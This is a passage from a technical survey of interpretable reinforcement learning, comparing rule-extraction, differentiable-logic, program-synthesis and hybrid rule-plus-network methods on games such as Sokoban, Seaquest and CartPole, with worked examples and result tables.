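Interventions support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. After they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had been trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Predicting the effect of such an edit is better evidence of understanding than a high fidelity score.

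### Extracting a procedure instead of a list

A list of situations and actions is a poor summary of a network that has learned to search. Four boxes and an agent can occupy an empty 8-by-8 board in about 38 million ways, and the right push also depends on the walls and targets. A wall on the far side of the board can decide whether a box should go left or down, so rules that test only nearby squares will fail on some levels. Rules could test the whole board instead, but each would then apply to very few positions. A predicate such as "this push keeps the level solvable" would make the list short, but computing it requires a search. The predicate's code would then contain the difficult part of the policy, as the code for Garrido-Merchán's path-finding predicate did.

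A short program can contain loops and searches, and extraction has already produced simple loops, such as the one in the Bowling machine. Programs can also be far more compact than finite-state machines. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognize balanced parentheses, and each counterexample let L\* handle only one more level of nesting, because a finite-state machine needs separate modes for each depth. A program can handle every depth with one counter that goes up at "(" and down at ")".

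But that program would describe the network incorrectly, because the network accepted some unbalanced strings. A tidy program may describe the task better than it describes what the network learned. The same risk exists in Sokoban, where a programmer can write a conventional solver. That solver may be enough if the aim is only to play well, but an auditor needs to know the procedure this particular network follows, including its tendency to choose whichever path connects first.

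Taufeeque and colleagues call their work on search a partial reverse-engineering. Their five-step procedure describes the search but is not a program that could play in the network's place, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no label. A complete program would also have to reproduce the network's biases toward certain directions and the separate channels it uses when two boxes will cross the same square at different times. Even with that program, a person would have to run the search to find out what the agent will do next.

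This work was easier because DRC's hidden state has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each square's plan. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks with this design. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of a different type, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. An agent that works from a moving camera may have no such map in its hidden state, which would make any procedure it has learned much harder to find.

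## Learning the rules during training instead

The alternative to copying a trained network is to train the rules themselves. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in whichever direction raises the return. Rules can't be adjusted slightly in this way, because a rule is either in the list or not, and its conditions are either true or false.

### Giving every candidate rule a weight

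Differentiable logic gets around this by letting truth values and rules count partially. Evans and Grefenstette introduced such a system in 2018 to learn general rules from examples, and Jiang and Luo adapted it to choose an agent's actions in 2019. In the key-and-door room, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. Write templates, such as "any action, if any two conditions hold", and generate every rule that fits them.
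2. Give each rule a weight between 0 and 1.
3. In each state, compute how far each rule's conditions hold, using a soft "and". If "holds the key" has a truth value of 0.9 and "beside the door" has 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.72.
4. Multiply this by the rule's weight. With a weight of 0.5, the rule supports "open" with a strength of 0.36.
5. Combine all the rules for the same action with a soft "or", such as $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. A second rule that supports "open" with 0.2 raises the total to 0.49.
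6. Turn the totals into action probabilities, let the agent act, and adjust the weights.
7. After training, delete the rules with low weights.

For the adjustment, Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use

$$W \leftarrow W + \delta\, \nabla_W \ln \pi(a \mid s), \qquad \delta = r + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s)$$

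Here $v$ is a critic, a separate network that estimates the return from a state, and $s'$ is the next state. If the action's result is better than the critic's estimate, $\delta$ is positive, and the weights shift to make that action more likely.

The templates are a serious limitation. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra and De Raedt, 2023) reports that both earlier systems allow only two conditions per rule. The rule for opening a door with a matching key has three: the agent holds the key, the key fits the door, and the agent is beside the door. To stay within the limit, a learner has to invent a helper predicate that means "holds a key that fits" and use it as a single condition. The helper predicate has no descriptive name, so a person has to work out what it means.

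Allowing longer rules creates far too many candidates. With three variables and five relations between two objects, there are 45 possible conditions. These form 990 pairs but 148,995 sets of four, and the learner would have to evaluate each one in every state. Hazra and De Raedt instead train a network to give each condition a probability of belonging to the rule for each action, so the network needs 45 outputs per rule instead of one per combination. They also penalize redundant conditions, using facts that somebody has to supply by hand. For example, if a rule already tests that X is less than Y and Y is less than Z, it doesn't need to test that X is less than Z.

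### Letting a trained network pick the candidates

NUDGE, the method from Delfosse and colleagues, uses a trained network to narrow down the candidates. It starts with very general rules, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and then works as follows:

1. Make new rules by adding one condition to each existing rule.
2. Score each new rule by how closely a policy consisting of that rule alone matches the network's action probabilities, correcting for how often the rule's conditions hold.
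3. Keep the best few and repeat.
4. Give the resulting rules random weights and train the weights on reward.

The network only determines which rules the search considers, so the final policy can differ from the network's. But if the network never chooses some action, every rule for that action scores the same and the search among those rules becomes random.

Delfosse and colleagues built three small games to test this. In GetOut, the agent fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding an enemy. In 3Fishes, it eats a smaller fish and dodges a bigger one, and in Loot, it opens chests with matching keys. NUDGE scored higher than a PPO network on 3Fishes, learned faster on Loot and was more consistent on GetOut. Without the network's guidance, the rule learner did worse than both NUDGE and PPO in all three games.

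The Atari results are less informative. NUDGE scored 6,259 on Asterix and 21.4 on Freeway, but an expert had supervised the choice of rules. The DQN it beat on Asterix is listed at 124.5, below the 235 for random play, so that comparison means little.

One reason to want rules is that people can edit them without retraining the agent. In a version of 3Fishes where color determines which fish is dangerous, Delfosse and colleagues replaced "is bigger" with "same color" in the rules and did no further training. The edited agent scored 3.6, while the unedited network scored −0.4.

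The policy depends on the weights of the rules as well as the rules themselves, though. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the rules but set every weight to 1, the score fell from 17.86 to 11.59 on GetOut and from 5.66 to 0.51 on Loot, where random play scores 0.57. Someone who read the Loot rules without their weights would therefore be reading a policy that plays no better than chance.

### How hardening can reverse a decision

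The discretisation gap is easiest to see in a soft decision tree, which sends each state down both branches with different weights. Suppose a split gives the left leaf a weight of 0.55 and the right leaf 0.45. The left leaf picks action A with probability 0.6, and the right leaf picks it with probability 0.1. The tree therefore picks A with probability

$$0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.375$$

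so it prefers B. To make the tree readable, someone hardens it, so that each state follows only the branch with the larger weight and each leaf always takes its most likely action. The state now goes left, and the tree picks A.

With these two leaves, the soft tree prefers A only if the left weight is above 0.8, so the two trees disagree when it is between 0.5 and 0.8. The number of states this affects depends on how steep the split is. If the left weight is $1/(1+e^{-kx})$, where $x$ is the distance past the threshold and $k$ is the steepness, the trees disagree for $x$ between 0 and about $1.39/k$. Making the split ten times steeper makes this range ten times narrower. But a steep split is almost flat away from the threshold, so gradient descent gets very little signal about where to move the threshold.

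Hardening soft trees can greatly reduce their performance. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained soft trees that scored a perfect 500 on CartPole but 128 after hardening.

### Training soft logic to be nearly hard

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, still harden the model after training, but they add penalties that push it close to true-or-false values beforehand. Truth values run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each unit in their logic layers computes

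$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

In this formula, $\delta$ sets whether the unit behaves like "and" or "or". Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 6. If $\delta = 1$, then $\beta = -6$. The total is 6 when both inputs are true and −6 when only one is, so the unit works as an "and". If $\delta = -1$, then $\beta = 6$, and one true input is enough, so it works as an "or". Training starts with $\delta$ close to zero and gradually increases its magnitude, because the model may not learn any rules if the units are strictly logical from the start.

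After training, Baugh and colleagues remove connections that barely affect the policy and set the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. This gives an ordinary logic program if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the policy needs to act randomly, they leave the last layer soft and write its probabilities into the rules.

They show both forms in a corridor where left and right are swapped in one cell. An agent that knows which cell it is in learned two rules: go left in the swapped cell and right everywhere else. An agent that sees only the walls beside it can't recognize the swapped cell. Its program goes right 96% of the time at the left end, and in the middle it goes left 58% of the time and right 42%.

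The gap remained in harder tasks. In Blackjack, the trained model won 42.2% of games, and the extracted program won 40.8%. In another task, the agent sees a 3-by-3 block of squares and has to pass through three doors. The model learned this in 26 of 32 runs, and 25 of those runs produced logic programs that finished in the fewest possible steps.

The remaining run shows how thresholding breaks a policy. One action depended on an "or" over three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the condition with the smallest weight was true. Before thresholding, the total was about −1.3, so the action was off. Thresholding set all three weights to 6, which raised the total to 6 and switched the action on alongside another one.

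When hardening does work, people can edit the resulting rules. Baugh and colleagues changed the door task so that the agent has to use its "toggle" action at the goal instead of walking into it. They rewrote a few rules and converted them back into a network, and the agent finished in the fewest steps without retraining.

### Training the hard tree directly

SYMPOL, the method from Marton and colleagues, trains a hard tree from the start. Each node compares one feature with one threshold, and each state follows a single branch. Rounding a branch weight to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so SYMPOL uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds when the tree chooses an action but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is only approximate, but the rewards during training come from the same tree that people later read.

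Hard trees are unstable to train because changing a split near the root can send many states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. They compared SYMPOL with soft trees, hardened soft trees, and trees up to eight levels deep that copy a network:

| Task | SYMPOL | Soft tree | Hardened soft tree | Copied tree | Network |
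|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −77 | −205 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 94 | −4 | −10 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −310 | −1343 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −124 | −221 | −150 | 241 |

SYMPOL avoids the gap. Its trees are also smaller, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292 for the copied trees. But copying works about as well on three of the five tasks, and none of the trees can land the spacecraft. Marton and colleagues say that single-feature splits may be a poor fit for physical relationships. SYMPOL did better on grid tasks. In one where the agent has to get past lava, it scored 0.953, compared with 0.799 for the copied tree and 0.760 for the network.

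Reading one of these trees also revealed a fault. In a grid task called DistShift, the agent reached the goal every time, but its tree checked only for lava and for an empty space on its left. The agent had learned to follow the wall, and it got stuck when Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree checked for the goal. The network had the same fault, but to find it there, someone would have had to think of the right test.

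### Hardening the program gradually

DiPRL, the method from Hu and colleagues, learns decision lists whose conditions are weighted sums of features. At each position in the list, the soft version assigns one probability to ending with an action and another to adding a condition, so the policy is a mixture of lists of different lengths. An older method, π-PRL, trains the same kind of mixture, then keeps only the most probable list. If three lists have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, this discards 60% of the mixture that produced the return.

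DiPRL adds a penalty on the entropy of these probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one list has all the probability. Hu and colleagues prove that hardening discards at most $1 - e^{-H}$ of the probability. For the three lists above, $H$ is 1.08, so the limit is 66%. By the end of training, the entropy can be so low that hardening discards less than 1%. DiPRL adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically, because a strong penalty early in training can lock in a poor list before the agent has explored better ones.

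These are the average scores over three runs:

| Task | π-PRL, soft | π-PRL, hardened | π-PRL, hardened and retrained | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pusher2D | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Retraining after hardening recovered the lost performance on DoorKey and Pusher2D but not on the two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. DiPRL produced the best hard program on all four tasks, although the soft mixture was still better on Ant CrossMaze. VIPER's trees, which copy a teacher, outscored DiPRL on Acrobot and MountainCar, so learning without a teacher isn't always better.

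The proof covers only the choice of list. DiPRL's conditions are also soft during training, and the entropy penalty doesn't make them steeper, so rounding them could still reverse a decision, as it did in the two-leaf tree.

On LunarLander, DiPRL scored 260, far above SYMPOL's −57. Training differed between the two papers, but much of the gap probably comes from DiPRL's use of weighted sums in its conditions, which also makes them harder to read. For example, its program for CartPole has a single condition, based on a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed.

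### Adding up the rules

Another option is to let several rules contribute to each decision. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (2025) builds on models that assign each rule a number and add up the numbers of the rules whose conditions hold. The conditions can be ordinary hard thresholds and the numbers can stay as decimals, so such an ensemble does not need hardening.

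These ensembles suit decisions that weigh many features. The network that pushes a cart right when four features sum to more than 1.95 took 670 clauses to represent when each clause was enough by itself to trigger a push right. An additive ensemble can represent the same stepped boundary with 36 one-condition rules. Each feature has nine thresholds, and each threshold it exceeds adds 1 to a total that starts at −17.5. The agent pushes right if the total is positive. But no single rule determines the action, so a person has to add up all the rules that apply.

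In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a rule ensemble to choose actions and a neural critic to estimate returns. They report that this approach matches or exceeds representative methods, including symbolic ones, across seven environments.

### When rewards are rare

All of these methods learn from the agent's own rewards, which is a problem when rewards are rare. In the key-and-door room, every reward is zero until the agent opens the door. If the critic's estimates also start at zero, $\delta$ stays at zero, and no rule's weight changes until the agent fetches the key, reaches the door and opens it by chance.

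Penalties can make this worse. In the Taxi task, the agent has to pick up a passenger and drop them off, and it loses points for trying either in the wrong place. With poor training settings, agents learned to attempt neither and just drove around until time ran out. Baugh and colleagues found settings that worked for an ordinary network but none that worked for their logic model, so they trained the logic model to copy the network. Even then, the hardened models failed to finish the task from about 3 of the 300 starting positions.

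A network often finds the reward more easily than a set of soft rules does. The rules can then learn from the network by copying its actions, as in Taxi, or by using it to choose candidate rules, as in NUDGE. This weakens the case for replacing extraction altogether.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can skip the soft stage by writing the policy as ordinary code, running it, and revising it based on a record of what went wrong. The finished program plays without the model. The program needs no hardening or rule templates, and it can contain loops and memory, which DiPRL's if-else language lacks. This approach is useful for building a readable agent, but it doesn't help audit a network that is already in use.

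Several groups have tried this on Atari games. Kuang, Rong and colleagues report Python programs that are competitive with deep reinforcement learning in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the structure of the program, and a numerical optimizer sets its parameters. The programs outscored PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps on all six games tested. That is a short run for Atari, but the programs stayed ahead on three games when PPO trained for many more steps. The method needed only 120 calls to the language model in total. However, 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far in the same run, so it is important to keep the best version and not just the latest.

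Those Atari programs received a ready-made list of objects. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), programs played from screenshots instead, choosing a new action every 200 milliseconds. The language model inspected frames and revised the code only between runs. In *Game2Player* (2026), programs played more than 300 browser games, but they read each game's state through a probe. Coding agents failed to produce an acceptable program for seven of the 50 games in the paper's benchmark.

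Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim, in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* They report that programs written by a coding agent matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience. They gave the agent, Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment. The tasks included multi-agent StarCraft battles, grid worlds, simulated physics and following written instructions. In some tasks, the agent could test its programs in the environment, while in others it had only a fixed set of recorded attempts.

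Source code helps when rewards are rare, because the language model can read what earns a reward instead of having to find it by chance. But a robot in a kitchen has no source code for its environment. Most of these benchmarks are also public and several years old, so the language model may have seen good solutions to them during its own training, and new environments would be a better test.

*AutoHarness* (2026) used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write programs that play 16 single-player text games. Compared with GPT-5.2 choosing every move itself with extended reasoning, the programs did better on three games, worse on five and the same on eight. They cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. This experiment left out two-player games, which are harder because a good policy often has to search through the opponent's possible replies, and the language model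 would then also have to write an accurate simulator of the game. For games with several players, *PolicyEvolve* (2025) instead keeps a pool of programs and adds a new one only after it wins more than 60% of its games against them.

A program in ordinary code can also grow too long to read easily. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) limits this by requiring every program for its 14 games to use the same small policy language, so that a game designer can inspect a program and change a single rule.

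## Combining rules with a neural network in one agent

In the Atari game Seaquest, a rule such as "surface when oxygen is low" can determine the submarine's next goal, but rules for lining up with a moving shark and firing at it would be long and fiddly. A network learns such movements fairly easily. Hybrid agents use both rules and a network, and differ mainly in how much control the rules have after training, which ranges from none to choosing every goal.

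### Rules that only guide training

Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, use rules to help a PPO network explore. During training, their first method raises the probability of every action that the rules recommend:

$$q(a) = \frac{w(a)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} w(b)\, \pi_\theta(b \mid s)}, \qquad w(a) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda \varepsilon_t & \text{if the rules recommend } a \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

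Here $q(a)$ is the adjusted probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi_\theta$ is the network's own policy, $\lambda$ is the researchers' trust in the rules (at most 1), and $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks during training, normally to zero. Suppose the network gives each of five actions a probability of 20% and the rules recommend one of them. At full strength, with $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon_t$ both at 1, that action's weight doubles and its probability rises to 33%. If the network had given it only 1%, it would rise to about 2%, so the rules add little when the network's own probability for an action is very low.

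The second method leaves the agent's choices alone and adds a term to the loss that training minimizes. It turns the rules into a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by giving each recommended action a weight of $\eta$ and every other action $1-\eta$, then dividing by the total. With $\eta = 0.9$ and one recommended action out of five, the reference probabilities are 69% for that action and about 8% for each of the others. The new loss is

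$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - \Theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\, \hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\Theta$ sets the strength of the rules, "clip" keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. When an action turns out well, the extra term pushes its probability up until it is 1.2 times the reference. In this example, that is 83% for the recommended action but only 9% for any other. If the agent has found no reward yet, $\hat{A}$ carries little useful information, and neither does the extra term.

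This probably explains much of the difference between the two methods. In DoorKey, with four keys on a 16-by-16 grid, only the first method came close to the best possible return. In WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving balls in a set order of colors, the first method reached a return of about 0.6 with two color sequences, and the second did worse than plain PPO. But in the harder OfficeWorld tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail, the second method started slowly but ended with the highest returns. Murari and colleagues also tested a reward machine, which gives extra rewards for progress through a series of subgoals. On the 8-by-8 DoorKey grid with four keys, its return stayed at zero.

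Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for DQN, which normally takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Their version favors the actions recommended by the rules when it chooses randomly and also rescales the action values, so the rules affect both kinds of decision. A confidence setting below 1 limits the rules' influence, which also shrinks along with $\varepsilon$. They report better performance than a reward machine on variants of OfficeWorld and DoorKey.

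Both papers present the rules as improving interpretability as well as learning speed. The interpretability claim is hard to accept for the finished PPO agents, because once $\varepsilon_t$ or $\Theta$ has fallen to zero, the agent is an ordinary network that may or may not still follow the advice it had during training.

### When the advice is wrong

Murari and colleagues took their rules from small, easy versions of each task and reused them unchanged in harder ones, so some of the rules are incomplete. For example, the rules for delivering coffee and mail cover only fetching the coffee and going to the office, so an agent that follows them arrives without the mail. On this task, the first method learned fastest at the start but leveled off slightly above 0.65, below the second method. The incomplete rules may be part of the reason, although their influence fades during training.

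In the second method, a high constant $\Theta$ often suppressed early exploration and left the agent with a worse policy, so Murari and colleagues let $\Theta$ decay. In the first method, keeping a little of the rules' influence until the end of training tended to help on the hardest tasks. The tests cover incomplete rules and different strengths of influence, but not deliberately false rules, such as "pick up a key that doesn't match the door", so it remains unclear how much a bad rule would hurt performance or how long the network would take to recover.

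### Overriding a trained policy to find its weaknesses

Rules can also act on a network that has finished training. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, use them to find situations where the network has failed to generalize. Their method, LEGIBLE, has six steps:

1. Run the policy for 600 attempts and record its states and actions.
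2. Estimate which features matter for each action with LIME, a tool that makes small changes to a state and checks how they affect the network's choice.
3. Mine rules with RIPPER, a standard rule learner, favoring the features that matter. Positive rules cover situations where the policy takes an action, and negative rules cover situations where it gives that action its lowest value. Keep rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time.
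4. Generalize each rule with symmetries that a person supplies.
5. Run the policy again while enforcing one family of generalized rules.
6. If the reward rises significantly, count this as a weakness in the policy.

For example, one rule mined from a Pac-Man level was "don't go north if there is no food to the north and a wall in the way". The rules mined for some other directions had extra conditions, so the policy had apparently learned to avoid walls in those directions only in certain circumstances. The supplied symmetry was a quarter turn, which gave the same rule for east, south and west. Enforcing all four rules increased the reward. In the driving tasks, the symmetries swapped left and right lanes and applied a rule about one nearby car to the others.

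To enforce the rules, the program first looks at the positive rules that apply. If they all prescribe the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the program changes the action values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ that a negative rule forbids}$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest remaining value. If two positive rules prescribe different actions, the program enforces neither, and the network selects the action. If the positive rules agree on an action that a negative rule forbids, the agent takes it anyway. Tappler and colleagues do not report how often either conflict occurs.

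In six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the generalized rule families revealed a weakness, compared with 0% to 4% for random rules of similar length. But in three of the five driving tasks, random rules revealed weaknesses more often than the generalized ones, for example 14% compared with 5% in the basic highway task. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not fit those tasks well, or that the policies have other faults. An improvement therefore shows that the policy could do better, but a missing symmetry may not be the cause. The 5% result in the highway task is also weak evidence, because up to about 5% of rule families that make no difference would pass their significance threshold by chance.

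They then combined the families that had helped, adding one at a time if the total reward rose:

| Task | Network alone | Network with rules | Network trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Pac-Man, original size, no capsules | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Fast highway | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 777 | 499 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

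The largest improvement the paper reports is 273%, though the averages for the fast highway imply about 303%. Either way, adding a few rules improved these policies more than doubling their training did. This is a good use of extracted rules because they can help without describing the whole network.

### Averaging two policies

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, run a logic policy and a neural policy side by side and mix their action probabilities:

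$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\, \pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid x) + (1-\beta)\, \pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid z)$$

The network takes the screen's pixels, $x$, as input, and the logic policy takes a list of objects, $z$. A second set of weighted rules determines the share $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each state. These rules include "use the network if an enemy is close" and "use the logic policy if nothing is around". GPT-4o wrote the rules from short English instructions. Training adjusts the network and all the rule weights together, with a small penalty when $\beta$ gets too close to 0 or 1, to keep both policies in use.

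| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| DQN | 2,696 | 2,794 | 253 |
| NUDGE | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| Human | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |

BlendRL beat the other agents by a wide margin, but NUDGE was at a disadvantage. Shindo and colleagues gave both agents the same rules, and they had deliberately not told GPT-4o that the player can shoot in Seaquest, punch in Kangaroo or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. They wanted to test whether BlendRL's network could make up for missing rules, and it did. NUDGE had no network to do this, so its 64 points in Seaquest are weak evidence of what a full set of rules could achieve. The appendix also lists changes to Kangaroo, such as removing the falling coconuts and repeating the first stage, so the human score for that game may not be comparable.

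Choosing $\beta$ with rules gave about twice the return of choosing it with a network in both Kangaroo and Seaquest. But the rules make the mixture depend on the object detector. When Shindo and colleagues hid some objects at random, performance fell significantly, because an agent that misses a nearby enemy may hand control to the logic policy at the wrong moment.

### Letting rules choose among neural skills

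The logic policy in BlendRL still picks individual movements. NEXUS leaves all of these to networks and uses rules only to choose the current goal. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) divides Seaquest into three skills: fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. Each skill has its own network and its own reward, but all three learn from the same experience, so a skill can improve while another is in control.

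At every step, a meta-policy selects a skill, and that skill's network selects the action. Emunds and colleagues tried three kinds of meta-policy: a network, a fixed list of rules, and rules that narrow down the skills before a network picks one. They compared these with PPO and with PQN, a variant of DQN that trains on many copies of the game at once. They also removed all the enemies after training, which makes the games easier for a person:

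| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest, no enemies | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 0 | 550 | 150 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 0 | 950 | 339 |
| NEXUS, network chooses | 2,101 | 0 | 1,889 | 551 |
| NEXUS, fixed rules choose | 2,229 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 449 |
| NEXUS, rules narrow, network chooses | 2,186 | 2,483 | 909 | 675 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 24,756 | 1,956 | 1,944 |

In ordinary Seaquest, the three versions of NEXUS score about the same, so the rules for choosing a skill add little to the score there. The separate skills seem to matter more. When Emunds and colleagues trained a single PQN network on combinations of the same skill rewards, it did far worse. The rules do affect how the agent spends its time. With fixed rules, the agent collected 12.4 divers per game, compared with 9.2 when a network chose the skills and 6.7 for PPO.

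When there are no enemies in Seaquest, the agents without rules score nothing, while the agent with fixed rules goes after divers and earns four times its usual score. The version in which a network makes the final choice gains much less. Its rules always permit the fighting skill, so the network can presumably keep choosing it even when there is nothing to fight.

BlendRL scored higher than NEXUS on both simplified games, although its Seaquest results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29,438. Emunds and colleagues attribute the higher scores to BlendRL's detailed hand-made logic. They say this logic takes more work to write, which is plausible, but they did not measure the work. BlendRL also scored only 1,956 in ordinary Kangaroo, far below the 12,619 reported in its own paper, so scores from different versions of a game shouldn't be compared directly.

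### Low oxygen and a shark nearby

Suppose the submarine's oxygen is at 8 and a shark is 30 pixels away, with no diver in sight and fewer than six on board. NEXUS treats oxygen below 10 as low and an enemy within 40 pixels as close, so there are reasons both to surface and to fight. The fixed rules settle this by their order:

1. If oxygen is low or all six divers are on board, surface.
2. If an enemy is close, fight.
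3. If a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A person can fully explain why the agent chose the surfacing skill: clause 1 applied, so the shark made no difference. The agent would do the same with the shark five pixels away, which may be a mistake. Only the fighting skill has an explicit penalty for losing a life, so the list gives control to a skill that is rewarded for refilling the oxygen but not directly penalized for hitting the shark. Somebody could add a clause for very close enemies, then another for very low oxygen, but each exception makes the list longer.

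The other version of NEXUS uses the rules to permit skills and a learned value to choose among them:

$$\text{skill} = \arg\max_{n \,:\, c_n(s) = 1} Q_{\text{meta}}(s, n)$$

Here $c_n(s)$ is 1 if the rules permit skill $n$ in state $s$, and $Q_{\text{meta}}$ is a network's estimate of the return from choosing it. The rules always permit fighting. They permit surfacing if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, and rescuing if a diver is available. In this situation, the agent can therefore surface or fight. If the network's estimates are 43 for surfacing and 41 for fighting, the agent surfaces. If the shark comes closer and the estimates change to 42 and 44, it fights.

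A person can still explain why the agent didn't try to rescue a diver and why surfacing was an option, but not why the agent chose surfacing over fighting. The rules apply in the same way before and after the shark moves, and none includes the distance to an enemy, so they don't even show that the shark affected the decision. The two values show which skill the network rated higher and by how much, but not why.

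The rules still guarantee that the agent never selects the surfacing skill when it has plenty of oxygen and fewer than six divers. But they only limit which skill is active, and the fighting skill's network can steer the submarine in any direction, including to the surface.

Emunds and colleagues measured how much the learned choice matters. The agent chose to surface in about 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it, and to rescue divers in about 30% of the steps where that was possible. When they replaced the learned choice with a random permitted skill, kept for at least 20 steps, returns dropped noticeably in both games, especially in Seaquest. A good part of the agent's performance therefore comes from a choice that the rules don't explain.

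### When the rules look more important than they are

BlendRL handles the same conflict by changing $\beta$. After training on Seaquest, the rule "use the network if an enemy is close" had a weight of 0.98, and "use the logic policy if oxygen is low" had a weight of 0.02. If $\beta$ is the first weight's share of the total, it is 0.98 in this situation. Suppose the logic policy moves up with a probability of 0.9 and the network with a probability of 0.05. The agent then moves up with a probability of

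$$0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.9 \approx 0.07$$

Anyone who finds "go up if oxygen is low" in the rule list would expect the agent to surface, but it almost certainly won't.

Shindo and colleagues tracked $\beta$ during training and found that control of the Seaquest agent shifted gradually from the logic policy to the network as the agent reached parts of the game with more enemies. This is useful, but $\beta$ measures which policy has control, not how much each contributes. If both policies would choose the same action, it doesn't matter which has more weight. Replacing the logic policy in a trained agent with random actions and measuring how far the score falls would test its contribution more directly. The PPO and NUDGE baselines don't provide this test because they were trained separately.

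The logic rules can also conflict. If one diver is to the left of the submarine and another is to the right, the rules for moving left and right both apply, with weights of 0.21 and 0.24. These weights are nearly equal, so the submarine could waste time going back and forth. Shindo and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

### Correcting what a language model wrote

Emunds and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft the skills, rewards and rules for NEXUS, then listed every change they made to the drafts. For Seaquest, they dropped a fourth skill for avoiding obstacles, set the thresholds for low oxygen and close enemies, and reordered the rules. GPT-4o had put avoiding nearby threats first, so with a suitable threshold its draft would have dodged the shark instead of surfacing. The draft also rewarded the fighting skill whenever the number of enemies dropped, which could happen because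 a shark swam off the screen. The final reward function rewards an increase in score and penalizes losing a life.

In Crafter, a survival game with resource gathering and tool making, the researchers kept GPT-4o's five skills but wrote the rewards themselves. In all the games, they also hand-wrote the rules that permit skills. The drafts date from July 2025, and a current model's drafts would probably need fewer corrections. The paper doesn't report how the agent plays with the unedited drafts or how long the corrections took.

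BlendRL's appendix prints some of the functions that GPT-4o wrote for its predicates, and at least two look wrong. The truth value of "all six divers are on board" is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{6-n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of divers on board and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps 0 to 0.5 and large positive numbers to nearly 1. With no divers on board, the value is already 0.54. The rule that hands control to the logic policy when all the divers are on board has a weight of 1.0, so this error would lower $\beta$ in the shark example from 0.98 to about 0.64.

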